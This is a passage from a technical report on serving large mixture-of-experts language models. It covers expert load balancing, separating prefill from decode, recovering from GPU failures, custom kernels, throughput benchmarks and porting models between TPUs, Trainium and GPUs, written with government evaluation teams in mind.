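Expert parallelism works best when every GPU gets the same number of tokens, but some experts receive more tokens than others, and the busiest experts change with the subject of the text. Suppose 100 tokens pass through a layer of the small model. They make 200 visits to experts, so an even split would give each of the four GPUs 50. If expert 3 gets 60 visits and the other seven get 20 each, GPU 2 has 80 visits and the other GPUs have 40. Those three GPUs then wait for about half the step. The operator can shorten the wait by putting a spare copy of expert 3 on GPU 1 and sending 20 of its visits there, so that GPUs 1 and 2 both have 60.

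The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a decode system that spreads each layer's experts across 320 GPUs in 40 nodes. Each layer has 256 experts that the router can choose from, and 256 of the GPUs hold one each. The other 64 GPUs hold extra copies of busy experts, along with the shared expert that every token uses. DeepSeek periodically updates its choice of which experts to copy, based on how many tokens each one receives from real users. The report suggests doing this every ten minutes for the prefill system but gives no interval for decode. DeepSeek later switched to a smaller layout with 144 GPUs, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Each of those GPUs holds two routed experts, which leaves room for 32 extra copies beyond the original 256.

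Moving the copies also takes time. In *Mixture-of-Experts Serving*, Huang, Lou and Xiao (2026) treat the choice of arrangement as a trade-off between the wait for the busiest expert, measured as its tokens divided by its copies, and the number of GPUs that have to load a different expert. They prove that finding the best arrangement is computationally hard (NP-hard) even when the copies never move, so operators use approximations. vLLM includes one based on DeepSeek's. vLLM records the load in every pass through the model, works out a new arrangement at set intervals and moves the weights without a restart.

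An evaluation team can leave this feature off. With 100 tasks running at once, each of DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts gets an average of about three tokens per decode step. Arithmetic becomes the limit at roughly 300 tokens, so even an expert that gets ten times the average adds very little time. On a single node, each GPU holds 32 experts per layer, and the busy and quiet ones partly balance out. Commercial services gain a little from fine adjustments. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) reports 4.9 percent more throughput on DeepSeek V4 from one refinement and between 0.8 and 7.3 percent more from another, which was tested on a system that already had spare copies.

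### Separate GPUs for prefill and decode

When prefill and decode run on the same GPUs, a long new prompt can delay the next token for other users. Large services therefore often use separate groups of GPUs for the two stages. One group processes the prompt and sends the KV cache to the other, which generates the answer.

Arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decode, so each group of GPUs can have the layout that suits its work. DeepSeek used 32 GPUs as the basic unit for prefill and 320 for decode. Using different chips for the two groups can also make sense. Liu calculates that 16 H20s running at half their peak rate need at least 256 milliseconds to read an 8,192-token prompt, compared with about 38 for 16 H100s. However, the H20 has slightly more memory bandwidth than the H100 and is well suited to decode.

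The main drawback is higher memory use, because each group has to store all the weights. If the operator of the small model assigns two GPUs to prefill and two to decode, each GPU has to hold half the model instead of a quarter. The KV cache also has to cross the network, which takes about 0.14 seconds for a 100,000-token prompt to DeepSeek-V3 over one 50 GB-per-second link.

Separating prefill from decode also requires a longer software setup. An SGLang example for the decode half alone specifies data-parallel attention across 16 GPUs, a special library for the expert exchanges, 32 spare experts, four named network devices and a limit of 2,048 simultaneous requests. This setup can perform very well at high traffic. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 22,300 output tokens per second per node on 12 nodes of H100s. But a small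 team has no customers who will notice a pause of a few seconds, so it should keep prefill and decode together and use the memory it saves for more tasks.

### When one GPU fails

The effect of a GPU failure depends on how the operator has split the model. If GPU 3 of the small model fails under tensor parallelism, a quarter of every matrix is gone and the model can't compute anything. Under pipeline parallelism, layer 3 is missing. Under expert parallelism, experts 5 and 6 are missing from every layer, and the other GPUs stop at the next exchange to wait for GPU 3. The other three GPUs carry on as before only under full data parallelism.

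*ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one failure every 7.9 hours on clusters of 1,024 GPUs. At the same rate per GPU, a 320-GPU system would have about one failure a day and a 16-GPU system about one every three weeks.

Huawei's ReviveMoE system keeps a model running on the remaining chips when one fails. It moves the interrupted requests to other chips, which reprocess each prompt and the part of the answer already written. It then reconnects the remaining chips and loads a version of the model's program precompiled for one fewer chip. Li and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-V3 on 80 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Recovery took 10.2 seconds, while restarting the serving software took 83.1 seconds. Both times depend on saved compilation results, and compiling from scratch took 12.9 minutes.

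The system also has to deal with the experts on the failed chip. If spare copies exist elsewhere, it uses those. It can also reassign a chip that was doing attention and load the missing experts onto it from disk, which is slower. The last option is to run without the missing experts and have the router choose the next best ones. Li and colleagues found this acceptable for small losses. When they removed the 1/32 of experts that each test used most, the average of ten benchmark scores fell from 0.683 to 0.681.

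That option is risky for an evaluation, because the average can hide a large loss in one skill. With the busiest eighth of the experts gone, the average was still 0.663, but the score on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, fell from 0.641 to 0.540. A team testing for a dangerous capability could miss it for the same reason. The team should instead restart with complete weights, which takes perhaps ten or fifteen minutes on a system like Hyperstack's, and have its evaluation harness save each task's results as the task finishes so that little work is lost.

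A GPU that slows down is harder to notice than one that fails. It delays all the others every time they exchange data, and ReviveMoE does not detect the slowdown. A small team could catch the problem with little effort by running the same short speed test each morning.

### Choosing a layout that works

A commercial service needs a layout that is cheap at high traffic, while an evaluation team needs one that fits in memory and gives correct answers. The simplest layout for an evaluation team is a single node. For DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* gives one command for a node of eight H200s. The command sets tensor parallelism to eight and turns on expert parallelism with a single switch. DeepSeek's own decode system used 40 times as many GPUs for a model of the same size.

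SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, saw a similar gap between getting DeepSeek V4 Pro to work and making it fast. The model ran well on Nvidia GPUs with vLLM and SGLang from the start, and engineers then spent thousands of hours speeding it up. An evaluation team can skip nearly all of that work and still get the improvements by installing a newer version of vLLM or SGLang.

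If a model needs more than one node, vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling* recommends tensor parallelism within each node and pipeline parallelism between nodes. Two nodes with eight GPUs each would use a tensor-parallel size of 8 and a pipeline-parallel size of 2. NVIDIA's *Multi-Node Deployment* describes tensor parallelism across all 16 GPUs as the simplest option to launch, but every all-reduce then crosses the network, so it works well only with fast links.

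vLLM's rule doesn't always give the fastest layout. Singhania and colleagues ran two Llama models on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer with four A100s per node. The combined layout was faster for many requests with long prompts and short answers, but tensor parallelism across all nodes was faster when answers were long, as in most tests of reasoning models. Neither scaled well, and for the 70-billion-weight model, tensor parallelism gained nothing beyond 16 GPUs. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) compared tensor and pipeline parallelism on a pair of linked desktop machines. Tensor parallelism raised median peak throughput to 1.59 times that of one machine and pipeline parallelism to 1.39 times, and only tensor parallelism shortened the wait for each token.

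A layout can be fast enough and still fail to run reliably. Singhania and colleagues found that vLLM's newer engine kept hanging when they used pipeline parallelism on a cluster run by Slurm, a common job scheduler, so they used the older engine for those tests. The layout is usually set by one or two numbers in a command, so a team can try both layouts and keep whichever runs reliably.

### Running a model on two Isambard-AI nodes

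Isambard's *Distributed vLLM Inference*, a tutorial for users of the UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer, shows how an operator splits a model among GPUs. Each node has four Nvidia GPUs. The example model is GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 70 GB of weights. It would fit on one GPU, but the tutorial splits it for practice.

1. The operator creates a software environment and installs vLLM and Ray, a program that coordinates work across machines. The installation runs on a GPU node so that it picks up the versions built for Nvidia GPUs.
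2. A script asks Slurm for two nodes, with eight GPUs in total, for four hours. It points to the weights on a shared disk and loads a module that lets the GPUs communicate over the machine's fast network.
3. The script starts Ray on one node, the "head", waits 20 seconds, and starts it on the other node with the head's address. A status command should then list two active nodes and eight GPUs.
4. The operator starts vLLM once, on the head node, with a tensor-parallel size of 8. Ray passes the work on to the second node. Loading takes several minutes.
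5. From another node, the operator runs a benchmark of 2,560 random prompts, up to 512 at a time, and compares the result with the one in the tutorial.

The tutorial also warns that the operator has to give vLLM the folder containing the weights, because the model's name alone is not enough with several nodes, and that the benchmark has to use the head node's address. vLLM sometimes gets stuck waiting for its processes to start, and the remedy is to cancel the command and run it again.

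Two further checks from vLLM's guide matter for a government team. Every node needs an identical software environment, which is easiest to ensure with containers (packaged copies of the software and everything it depends on). On clusters with InfiniBand, a common fast network, the detailed log should contain "GDRDMA", meaning the network adapters read GPU memory directly. If it contains "Socket", the data is taking a much slower route, which the team may not notice because the model will still give correct answers.

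Ray lets anyone who can connect to it run any code, and vLLM sends traffic between nodes unencrypted. So a team with a developer's closed weights would have to keep these nodes on a private network that no other users can reach.

In Isambard's benchmark, one node processed 35,818 tokens per second, counting both prompts and answers, while two nodes processed 20,989. The average time between output tokens rose from 27 to 47 milliseconds. Isambard attributes the loss to communication between the nodes and possibly to batches too small to keep eight GPUs busy. Running a separate copy of the model on each of the eight GPUs would have avoided the communication, since this model fits on one GPU.

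## Measured serving speed and the software written to reach it

Two teams can run the same weights on the same GPUs and get very different speeds. Much of the difference comes from kernels, the small programs that each perform one operation of the model on a particular chip. Inference engines include general-purpose kernels that work for most models, and engineers write faster ones for the operations that take the most time. An evaluation team needs to know how much of this specialist work it can skip. A useful yardstick is a large evaluation with 1,000 tasks and 10,000 output tokens per task, or 10 million in total.

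### Why general-purpose code is slow

Developers write most models in PyTorch, a library of basic operations such as multiplication, addition and normalization. Each operation usually runs as a separate GPU program, called a kernel. The server's CPU launches the kernel, and the GPU reads the inputs from memory, does the arithmetic and writes the result back, often only for the next kernel to read it again. When a model generates text for one user, each step involves so little arithmetic that launching kernels and moving data can take most of the time.

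Engineers therefore "fuse" several operations into one kernel that keeps the intermediate results on the chip. In each of Kimi K3's 69 linear-attention layers, every new token needs a short convolution, an update to the layer's stored summary, a gate and a normalization. vLLM fused these into one kernel. It had also been preparing some bookkeeping data for these layers with a series of small PyTorch operations borrowed from another model's code. Replacing them with a dedicated version cut the preparation time from 870 to 34 microseconds for a single user.

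General-purpose matrix multiplication code is tuned for large matrices, so it is poorly suited to processing a single token, which requires multiplying a large matrix by a very thin one. vLLM's own kernel for thin matrices was 8 to 100 percent faster than Nvidia's standard library and cut the total delay by about 10 percent.

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes 15 rounds of such improvements. Removing unnecessary launches and copies added about 20 tokens per second for a single user, new computation kernels from Nvidia added 10, merging computation into the exchanges between GPUs added 28, and running independent steps side by side added 10. The final speed was about 113 tokens per second, so the model would have run at roughly 45 without this work, which is still usable for an evaluation. After each change, the engineers checked the model's score on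 the GSM8K mathematics problems to make sure they had not broken anything.

Without suitable kernels, a model can be too slow to evaluate. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro ran at only 1 to 2 tokens per second per user on AMD chips on release day. At that speed, a 10,000-token answer takes roughly one and a half to three hours. AMD's engineers increased throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days, almost entirely by replacing general PyTorch code with proper kernels.

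### DeepSeek's attention, multiplication and communication kernels

In February 2025, DeepSeek (2025) began publishing parts of its serving software, one a day. Three of them cover the main operations of a mixture-of-experts model.

FlashMLA is a GPU kernel that computes attention during decode. For every new token, the GPU has to read the request's whole KV cache, and requests in the same batch have caches of very different lengths. The kernel reads caches stored in blocks of 64 tokens, which makes requests of different lengths easier to fit into memory. According to *FlashMLA*, it reads up to 3,000 GB per second on an H800, about 90 percent of the chip's peak memory bandwidth, and reaches 580 trillion operations per second when arithmetic is the limit. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) lists the H800's 16-bit peak as 989 trillion, so even this specialized kernel leaves about 40 percent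 of the arithmetic capacity unused.

DeepGEMM multiplies matrices of 8-bit numbers. These numbers cover a narrow range, so small blocks of them share a scaling factor, which the kernel has to apply as it multiplies. The GPU's matrix units also lose precision when they add up many 8-bit products. According to *DeepGEMM*, the kernel compensates by moving partial sums to the chip's more precise ordinary arithmetic units. It can also process several experts in one launch even when they receive different numbers of tokens. SourcePulse's *open-infra-index by deepseek-ai* lists DeepGEMM's top speed as more than 1,350 trillion operations per second, about 68 percent of the H800's 8-bit peak, with about 300 lines of core code. Although the code is short, writing it required detailed knowledge of the chip.

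DeepEP handles the dispatch and combine exchanges of expert parallelism. It has a high-throughput mode for prefill and a low-latency mode for decode. The decode mode reserves a fixed amount of memory and stops with an error if a batch needs more. DeepEP matters most when experts are spread over many nodes, so a team that runs its model on one node with a simple layout can do without it.

Kernels like these often work only on particular chips and for particular matrix sizes. DeepGEMM at first ran only on Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H200, H800 and H20. Shan and colleagues describe a kernel in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's inference engine, that was written for token representations of 4,096 numbers, while DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 7,168. At first the engine stopped with an error message. Nvidia's engineers then removed the check that caused it, and for more than a week the engine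 ran without crashing but generated corrupted text under its default settings. Because a new kernel can produce wrong answers, an evaluation team should rerun its correctness tests after installing one.

### What the large DeepSeek benchmarks measured

DeepSeek's figures cover the 24 hours ending at noon Beijing time on February 28, 2025. DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), a translation of the company's disclosure, reports that DeepSeek served V3 and R1 on an average of 226.75 nodes, each with eight H800s. The nodes received 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. For 56 percent of the input tokens, the system reused results stored on disk instead of recomputing them.

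Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports speeds of 73,700 input tokens per second for each prefill node and 14,800 output tokens per second for each decode node. Dividing the daily totals by these speeds gives about 95 prefill nodes and 131 decode nodes, which add up almost exactly to the reported average number of nodes. Averaged over all the nodes, the speeds were about 31,000 input and 8,600 output tokens per second per node. Excluding input tokens whose results were already stored, each prefill node processed about 32,000 tokens per second.

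In May 2025, LMSYS combined SGLang with DeepGEMM, DeepEP and DeepSeek's load balancer for experts. On a cluster of 12 H100 nodes, the system reached 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per node with 2,000-token prompts. The engineers tested prefill and decode separately and kept the nodes under test fully loaded. The prefill test used four nodes and the decode test used nine, for a total of 13, so the 12-node cluster could not have produced both results at the same time.

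The table converts the decode results to tokens per second per GPU.

| System | Text per request | Tokens/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, H800 | 4,989 tokens on average | 1,850 |
| SGLang, H100 (May 2025) | 2,000 tokens | 2,785 |
| SGLang, H20 (September 2025) | 4,096 tokens | 713 |
| vLLM, H200 (December 2025) | — | 2,200 |
| SGLang, GB200 | 2,000 tokens | 7,583 |

SGLang's 50 percent lead over DeepSeek's own software can't be credited to the software alone, because the two were measured under different conditions. SGLang's test requests were less than half as long, so the GPUs had less cache to read for each token. Each GPU also handled 256 requests at once, which gave each user about 11 tokens per second. DeepSeek's users got 20 to 22, according to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025). DeepSeek's throughput figure is also an average over a day of real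 traffic, while LMSYS measured SGLang in a test with a steady full load.

For a closer comparison, LMSYS used 4,000 tokens of text and 128 requests per GPU, and got 17,373 tokens per second per node. That is 6.6 percent below a benchmark that DeepSeek had published separately from its production figures. But LMSYS simulated the speculative decoding that DeepSeek's system uses, by adding dummy work and assuming that the model would accept 70 percent of the predicted tokens.

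vLLM attributes its rise from about 1,500 to 2,200 tokens per second per H200 to faster kernels and to overlapping communication with computation. Its headline figure doesn't specify the text length or the speed for each user. The GB200 is a newer Nvidia chip, and its NVL72 version joins 72 GPUs with NVLink, which avoids sending data over a slower network. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* reports 2.7 times the H100's decode speed, after engineers had rewritten the multiplication, attention and communication software for the new chips. LMSYS had not yet optimized small batches on a single node and expected them to run far below the hardware's potential. A small evaluation team with brand-new chips would probably have the same problem.

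The baseline is the most useful figure in the May 2025 test for an evaluator. For this baseline, LMSYS ran DeepSeek-V3 in a simpler layout with 16 GPUs per copy. The optimized decode system was 5.2 times as fast, so the simple layout generated about 4,300 tokens per second per node. At full load, two such nodes could generate the yardstick's 10 million tokens in about 20 minutes. Real evaluations would take longer because of time spent on prompts and tool calls and because the GPUs wouldn't stay fully loaded, but a fivefold speedup would still save only hours.

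### How long it took to match DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3's weights in late December 2024, started publishing its serving code on February 24, 2025, and described the whole system about a week later. LMSYS announced its result on May 5, so outside engineers came close to DeepSeek's speed a little over four months after the release of the weights and ten weeks after the first code release. Other teams needed less time once LMSYS had published its own code. SGLang (2025) reported in release notes dated June 10 that more than six industry teams had reproduced the result.

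LMSYS's acknowledgements for the ten weeks of work name 21 SGLang engineers and contributors, along with staff from Nvidia, LinkedIn, the cloud provider and other groups. The post lists 28 changes to SGLang's code. Prefill was still 20 percent slower than DeepSeek's published benchmark when some experts were busier than others, so the match was approximate.

Engineers now start tuning serving software sooner, but the work still takes weeks. Shan and colleagues found that vLLM's throughput for DeepSeek V4 Pro on Nvidia B200s rose by a factor of about 1.7 in the six weeks after the model's release in April 2026. On B300s, SGLang became three times as fast in less than a week.

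A government team with closed weights would have neither the published kernels nor hundreds of outside users to find bugs. If the developer supplied its own serving code and the government used the same chips, the team could skip most of this work. Otherwise, it would probably need more than ten weeks to match the developer's efficiency, since the SGLang engineers started with DeepSeek's kernels and a mature engine.

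### Comparing chips at the same speed per user

Benchmarks are easier to compare when they use the same workload and the same speed per user. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* says every inference system has to balance total output against speed per user. At one extreme, NVIDIA's *How to get best performance on DeepSeek-R1 in TensorRT-LLM* describes a setup that gives a single user 274 tokens per second, but uses eight GPUs to do it, so each produces only about 34.

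InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, uses prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. The following results for DeepSeek R1 come from SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* and SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*:

| Tokens/s per user | H100, tokens/s per GPU | H200, tokens/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 116 | 1,388 |
| 50 | 74 | 982 |
| 75 | 50 | 647 |
| 100 | 26 | 249 |
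| Highest total at any speed | 1,376 | 2,965 |

At 50 tokens per second per user, the H200 is 13 times as productive as the H100, mainly because it has more memory. R1 fits on one H200 node with over 400 GB to spare but needs at least two H100 nodes, and the traffic between those nodes makes it hard to give each user 50 tokens per second without leaving most of the GPUs' capacity idle. Chip speed explains much less of the gap, since the two chips have the same arithmetic speed and the H200's memory is only 1.4 times as fast.

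The prices on these pages show that the totals include prompt tokens, which make up about eight-ninths of the text. At 50 tokens per second per user, the H200 result corresponds to about 17 users per node and the H100 result to little more than one.

Differences in testing probably also account for some of the gap. SemiAnalysis tried 161 configurations on the H200 between December 2025 and May 2026, but only 72 on the H100, all in one week in February. LMSYS's separate prefill and decode speeds from 2025 suggest well-tuned H100s could process roughly 5,000 tokens per second per GPU with InferenceX's mix of prompts and answers, although longer prompts would lower that somewhat, while InferenceX's best H100 result is 1,376. The H100 column is therefore better evidence about the setups SemiAnalysis tested than about the chip's limits.

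The pages also list a fastest time to first token of 0.1 milliseconds, which is impossible for an 8,000-token prompt. The unit is probably meant to be seconds. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports even higher throughput on newer chips, at 1,779 tokens per second per GPU for the same speed per user.

An evaluation team can usually accept slow responses if many tasks run at once. Under those conditions, the gap between the H200 and the H100 narrows to about 2 to 1, so a team that already has enough H100s has little reason to wait for H200s. The larger gap matters more for researchers who work with the model interactively and for tests with time limits.

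### Kimi K3 in its first week

Kummer's *It's Time to Deploy* describes running Kimi K3 on eight rented B300s two days after Moonshot AI published the weights on July 27, 2026. The node cost $56.79 per hour. A single user got between 77 and 101 tokens per second. At full load the node generated 5,240 tokens per second in total, although nobody had yet tuned the expert kernels for this setup. At that total rate, generating the yardstick's 10 million tokens would take 32 minutes and cost about $30.

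Few evaluations would keep the node that busy. Kummer's benchmark sent only six streams of requests to a server with room for 512, and each token cost about 14 times as much as through Moonshot's paid service. The benchmark software was set to a concurrency of 50 but sent its requests one after another. An evaluation team can check for this fault by adding up the durations of all the calls. If the sum equals the total running time, the calls did not overlap.

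The first configuration also gave misleading results. The benchmark asked K3 to find warning signs in company filings and return them as JSON, a structured text format. Without an option that separates reasoning from the final answer, vLLM forced every token to fit the JSON format, so the model couldn't reason first. K3 found 42 percent of the warning signs, and no error message appeared. With the recommended settings it found 61 percent, close to the 64 percent it found through Moonshot's service. The model was running after two days, but it wasn't ready for a trustworthy first experiment until Kummer had found this fault.

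Other users also got K3 working quickly. Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how a small provider with no early access put the model online on release day, using two B200 nodes. That setup could safely handle only two long agent sessions at a time, and it stalled when the engineers tried four. The company moved to B300s and made the model generally available by August 1. Because the company was already serving about a trillion tokens a week, a team with no existing serving operation should expect to take longer.

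Umans AI's tests also show why Kummer's 5,240 tokens per second is hard to compare with other results. With new 8,192-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, Umans AI got at most 907 output tokens per second from a single B300 node. Kummer measured prompt reading separately, at 21,500 tokens per second. If the node did both, his figures would imply about 1,750 output tokens per second on Umans AI's workload. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the number of simultaneous requests. Even at 907 tokens per second, the yardstick evaluation would take about three hours.

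On older H200s, the Hugging Face user who got 16.8 tokens per second for one request reached 147 tokens per second with 54 requests at once. At that speed, the same evaluation would take 19 hours. To get the official settings to work, the user had to specify which network connection each node should use and move a cache of compiled kernels off the shared disk, where 16 processes were overwriting each other's files and crashing. An experienced administrator can find faults like these in a day or two, but a new team may need much longer.

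### The work behind release-day support

These quick starts depended on engine support that several companies had prepared before the release. vLLM (2026) explains that Moonshot AI, at vLLM's suggestion, announced K3 before releasing the weights so that engineers would have time to work with a final version of the model. Moonshot AI shared the architecture in advance and contributed the first version of the K3 code. Nvidia and AMD helped with kernels, and selected partners tested the result. According to Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now*, one of the launch providers ran pre-release versions of both vLLM and SGLang.

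The preparation was necessary because K3 differs so much from earlier models. LMSYS found that none of SGLang's existing expert kernels worked without changes, since K3 uses a different activation function and runs its experts on a compressed version of each token. Most of the existing code had worked for the earlier Kimi K2.5 because it was similar to models SGLang already supported.

Release-day support has become common for major open models. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) announced it for both inference and training, and vLLM did the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek has promised to coordinate with engine developers and chipmakers before future launches. But an engine that supports a model may not run on a particular agency's machines. The vLLM instructions for Moonshot AI's K3 require a recent Nvidia driver, and a team on a shared government cluster may have to wait for its administrators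 to install one.

For closed weights, engineering time would therefore be counted from when engineers first see the architecture, rather than from release as in "two days after release", unless the developer supplies a finished engine. A new architecture could add weeks before the model produces correct text at any speed.

### A 975-billion-weight model on eleven PCs

Berenbaum, Parij and Venkatachalam (2026), in *Cascadia*, ran Inkling on eleven Intel PCs, each with 64 GB of memory, connected by ordinary gigabit Ethernet. Inkling has 975 billion weights, 41 billion of them active for each token. They stored the expert weights at 4 bits and used pipeline parallelism to split the model across the PCs, with six consecutive layers on each.

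Berenbaum and colleagues used ordinary hardware but wrote their own engine, which converts Inkling's experts into a form that Intel's graphics software can run efficiently and keeps the numbers within the range of 16-bit arithmetic. One improvement cut the time for certain layers from 8.1 to 4.5 milliseconds. They built on their own earlier work, and one of the three is an Intel employee.

The PCs generated about 8 tokens per second for a single user and 60 per second in total for 88 users. At the combined rate, they would write the yardstick's 10 million tokens in 46 hours, but each of the 88 users would wait about four hours for a 10,000-token answer. The throughput test used short prompts and 128-token answers, with room for only 1,024 tokens per request.

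Longer prompts took much longer to process. The first token took 75 seconds for a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, almost 8 minutes for 16,000, and 1 hour 50 minutes for 64,000. For 128,000 tokens, it had not appeared after six hours. The delay came from attention, not memory. The engine computed attention for a single request on only one processor core of each PC, and at 64,000 tokens the graphics chips were busy only 9 percent of the time. Berenbaum and colleagues suggest spreading attention over more cores and then moving it to the graphics chip, but they have not measured how much either would help.

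A government team could use a system like this for short questions or to try out its evaluation software before renting GPUs. The team would need to run further tests before trusting the scores, because the checks tested only whether the model could answer twelve questions with known answers and find a code hidden in a long text. Long agent tasks are impractical at these speeds because an agent's prompt can easily grow to tens of thousands of tokens.

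## Moving a model between TPUs, Trainium and GPUs

Public inference engines support Nvidia GPUs best, but developers of closed models use other chips too. Anthropic serves Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs, and Google runs Gemini on its own TPUs. A government that owns only GPUs could therefore receive weights with serving software that doesn't run on its machines. Moving a model to another kind of chip, which engineers call "porting", barely changes the weights but changes much of the software around them. A mistake in that software can make the model's output worse without stopping the model.

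### Two routes from model code to chip

On Nvidia GPUs, most developers use PyTorch, which normally launches a kernel for each operation as soon as the program reaches it. Engineers usually write these kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

Engineers usually run models on TPUs using JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, and a compiler called XLA. JAX first records a function's operations as a graph, without doing the arithmetic. XLA then turns the whole graph into a program for the chip, determining which operations to merge and how to arrange the numbers in memory. Engineers can write their own TPU kernels in a system called Pallas, but the compiler handles most of the remaining work.

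*How to migrate From Nvidia GPU to Google TPU* (qihqi, 2026) draws on the engineer's three years of moving PyTorch users to TPUs, and concludes that moving to TPUs means moving to JAX. A compiled program works only with arrays of particular shapes, so new shapes trigger another compilation. PyTorch usually runs one process per GPU, with code that specifies every exchange of data. JAX usually runs one process per server, and the compiler adds most of the exchanges after the programmer specifies how to divide each array.

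Google has tried several ways to spare PyTorch users this rewrite. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes three successive designs for running vLLM on TPUs. The first automatically collected PyTorch operations into graphs. The second uses a JAX version of the model if one exists and otherwise translates the PyTorch code into JAX. The third, TorchTPU, makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device. In early September 2026 it was still in private beta, with an open-source release planned for October. TorchTPU still relies on XLA and on kernels written for TPUs, so it avoids rewriting the model code but not the kernel work.

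Trainium is closer to the TPU in this respect. Amazon's Neuron compiler takes a graph from PyTorch or JAX and compiles it for the chip, and engineers write custom kernels with a separate tool called NKI.

### What carries over and what engineers redo

| Part | What happens in a port |
|---|---|
| Weight values | They carry over if the new chip supports their number format |
| Mathematical definition | It carries over, but engineers may have to write it again in JAX |
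| Tokenizer and prompt format | They carry over, but the new engine may handle them differently |
| Weight names and layout | A script renames, transposes and merges arrays |
| Division among chips | Engineers choose a new one to suit the number of chips and their links |
| Kernels | Engineers replace or rewrite them |
| Arithmetic precision | Engineers set and check it again for each sensitive operation |
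| Sampling code | Engineers adapt it to the new chip and test it again |

The amount of kernel work depends on the model's dimensions. Recent TPUs multiply matrices in blocks of 256 by 256 numbers and fill any unused space with zeros. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that attention heads 64 numbers wide, as in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, can use at most a quarter of that capacity. Nvidia GPUs use smaller blocks and lose almost no capacity. A model that fits the TPU's blocks needs weeks of work on scheduling, serving and tuning, but a model that doesn't fit them needs new kernels before it can match GPU performance.

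A chip may also not support a model's number format. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, handles 8-bit numbers directly but not 4-bit ones. To run Kimi K3 on it, engineers could convert the 4-bit expert weights to 8 bits in advance, which would take nearly twice the memory, or convert them during each calculation, which would slow the model down.

Two chips can give different results even when they nominally use the same number format. According to a PyTorch tutorial, a TPU can approximate 32-bit multiplication by splitting each number into two or three parts and making three or six passes, but it makes only one pass by default. If the GPU version of a model used full 32-bit arithmetic, a TPU port that keeps this default will produce slightly different numbers.

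### One attention layer from GPU to TPU

Five engineers, Kishnani, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU*, adapted a GPU recipe for Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. Most of the model's 60 layers use sliding-window attention, in which each token looks back over only a limited stretch of text. Such a layer has 32 query heads, which compare the current token with earlier ones, and 16 heads that supply the keys and values they use. Each head works with 256 numbers. Using the layouts that Kishnani and colleagues describe, a port of one layer goes like this:

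1. **Match the names.** The PyTorch files store the query, key, value and output matrices separately. The JAX version uses different names for the query and output matrices and combines the keys and values in one array.
2. **Rearrange the numbers.** The key matrix has 4,096 rows, or 16 heads times 256, and the value matrix has the same shape. A script transposes both, cuts the 4,096 into heads and stacks the two matrices. Stacking them in the wrong order would cause no error message, but the model would produce nonsense.
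3. **Divide the heads.** With four chips, each gets 8 query heads and 4 key-value heads. The ten layers that attend to the full text have only four key-value heads, so eight chips would get half a head each, which the training software can't handle. Serving engines usually copy heads in this situation, and the engineers did serve the model on eight chips with vLLM.
4. **Replace the attention kernel.** A TPU kernel may already exist but have poor default settings. When Sail Research ran a Gemma model on TPUs, SGLang's JAX version handled queries in blocks of 32 and kept fetching the same keys from memory. Blocks of 512 cut the time for the sliding-window layers from 1.54 to 0.26 milliseconds.
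5. **Compile and compare.** The first training step took three to eight minutes because of compilation. Before moving on to the next layer, a careful team gives the old and new versions the same input and compares their outputs.

Some of the problems came from setting up the machines rather than from the mathematics. The 62.5 GB download filled the machine's 97 GB boot disk and crashed the loading process, so the engineers redirected the download to system memory. On the newer TPUs, only one of the two system images they tried recognized the chips.

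Porting a fine-tuning run to another chip can easily change the experiment. Kishnani and colleagues used the same hyperparameters to fine-tune a model on TPUs and on GPUs. The TPU-trained model solved 64.1 percent of 156 chip-design problems on the first attempt, compared with 69.7 percent for the GPU-trained one. But the GPU recipe trained the model on the whole text, including prompts, while the TPU recipe trained it only on the answers, about 15 percent of the tokens. The scores therefore can't show whether the chips made any difference.

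### Three faults in serving Claude

Developers with large engineering teams also make mistakes when they run one model on several kinds of chip. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three overlapping faults, which occurred despite the company's "strict equivalence standards" for Claude on Trainium, GPUs and TPUs.

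| Fault | Share of requests affected | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16 percent in the worst hour | August 5 to mid-September, with fixes from September 4 |
| Wrong characters in the output (TPUs) | No figure given | August 25–28 for Opus 4 and 4.1, August 25 to September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| Most likely token missing (TPUs) | No figure given | From late August to September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 |

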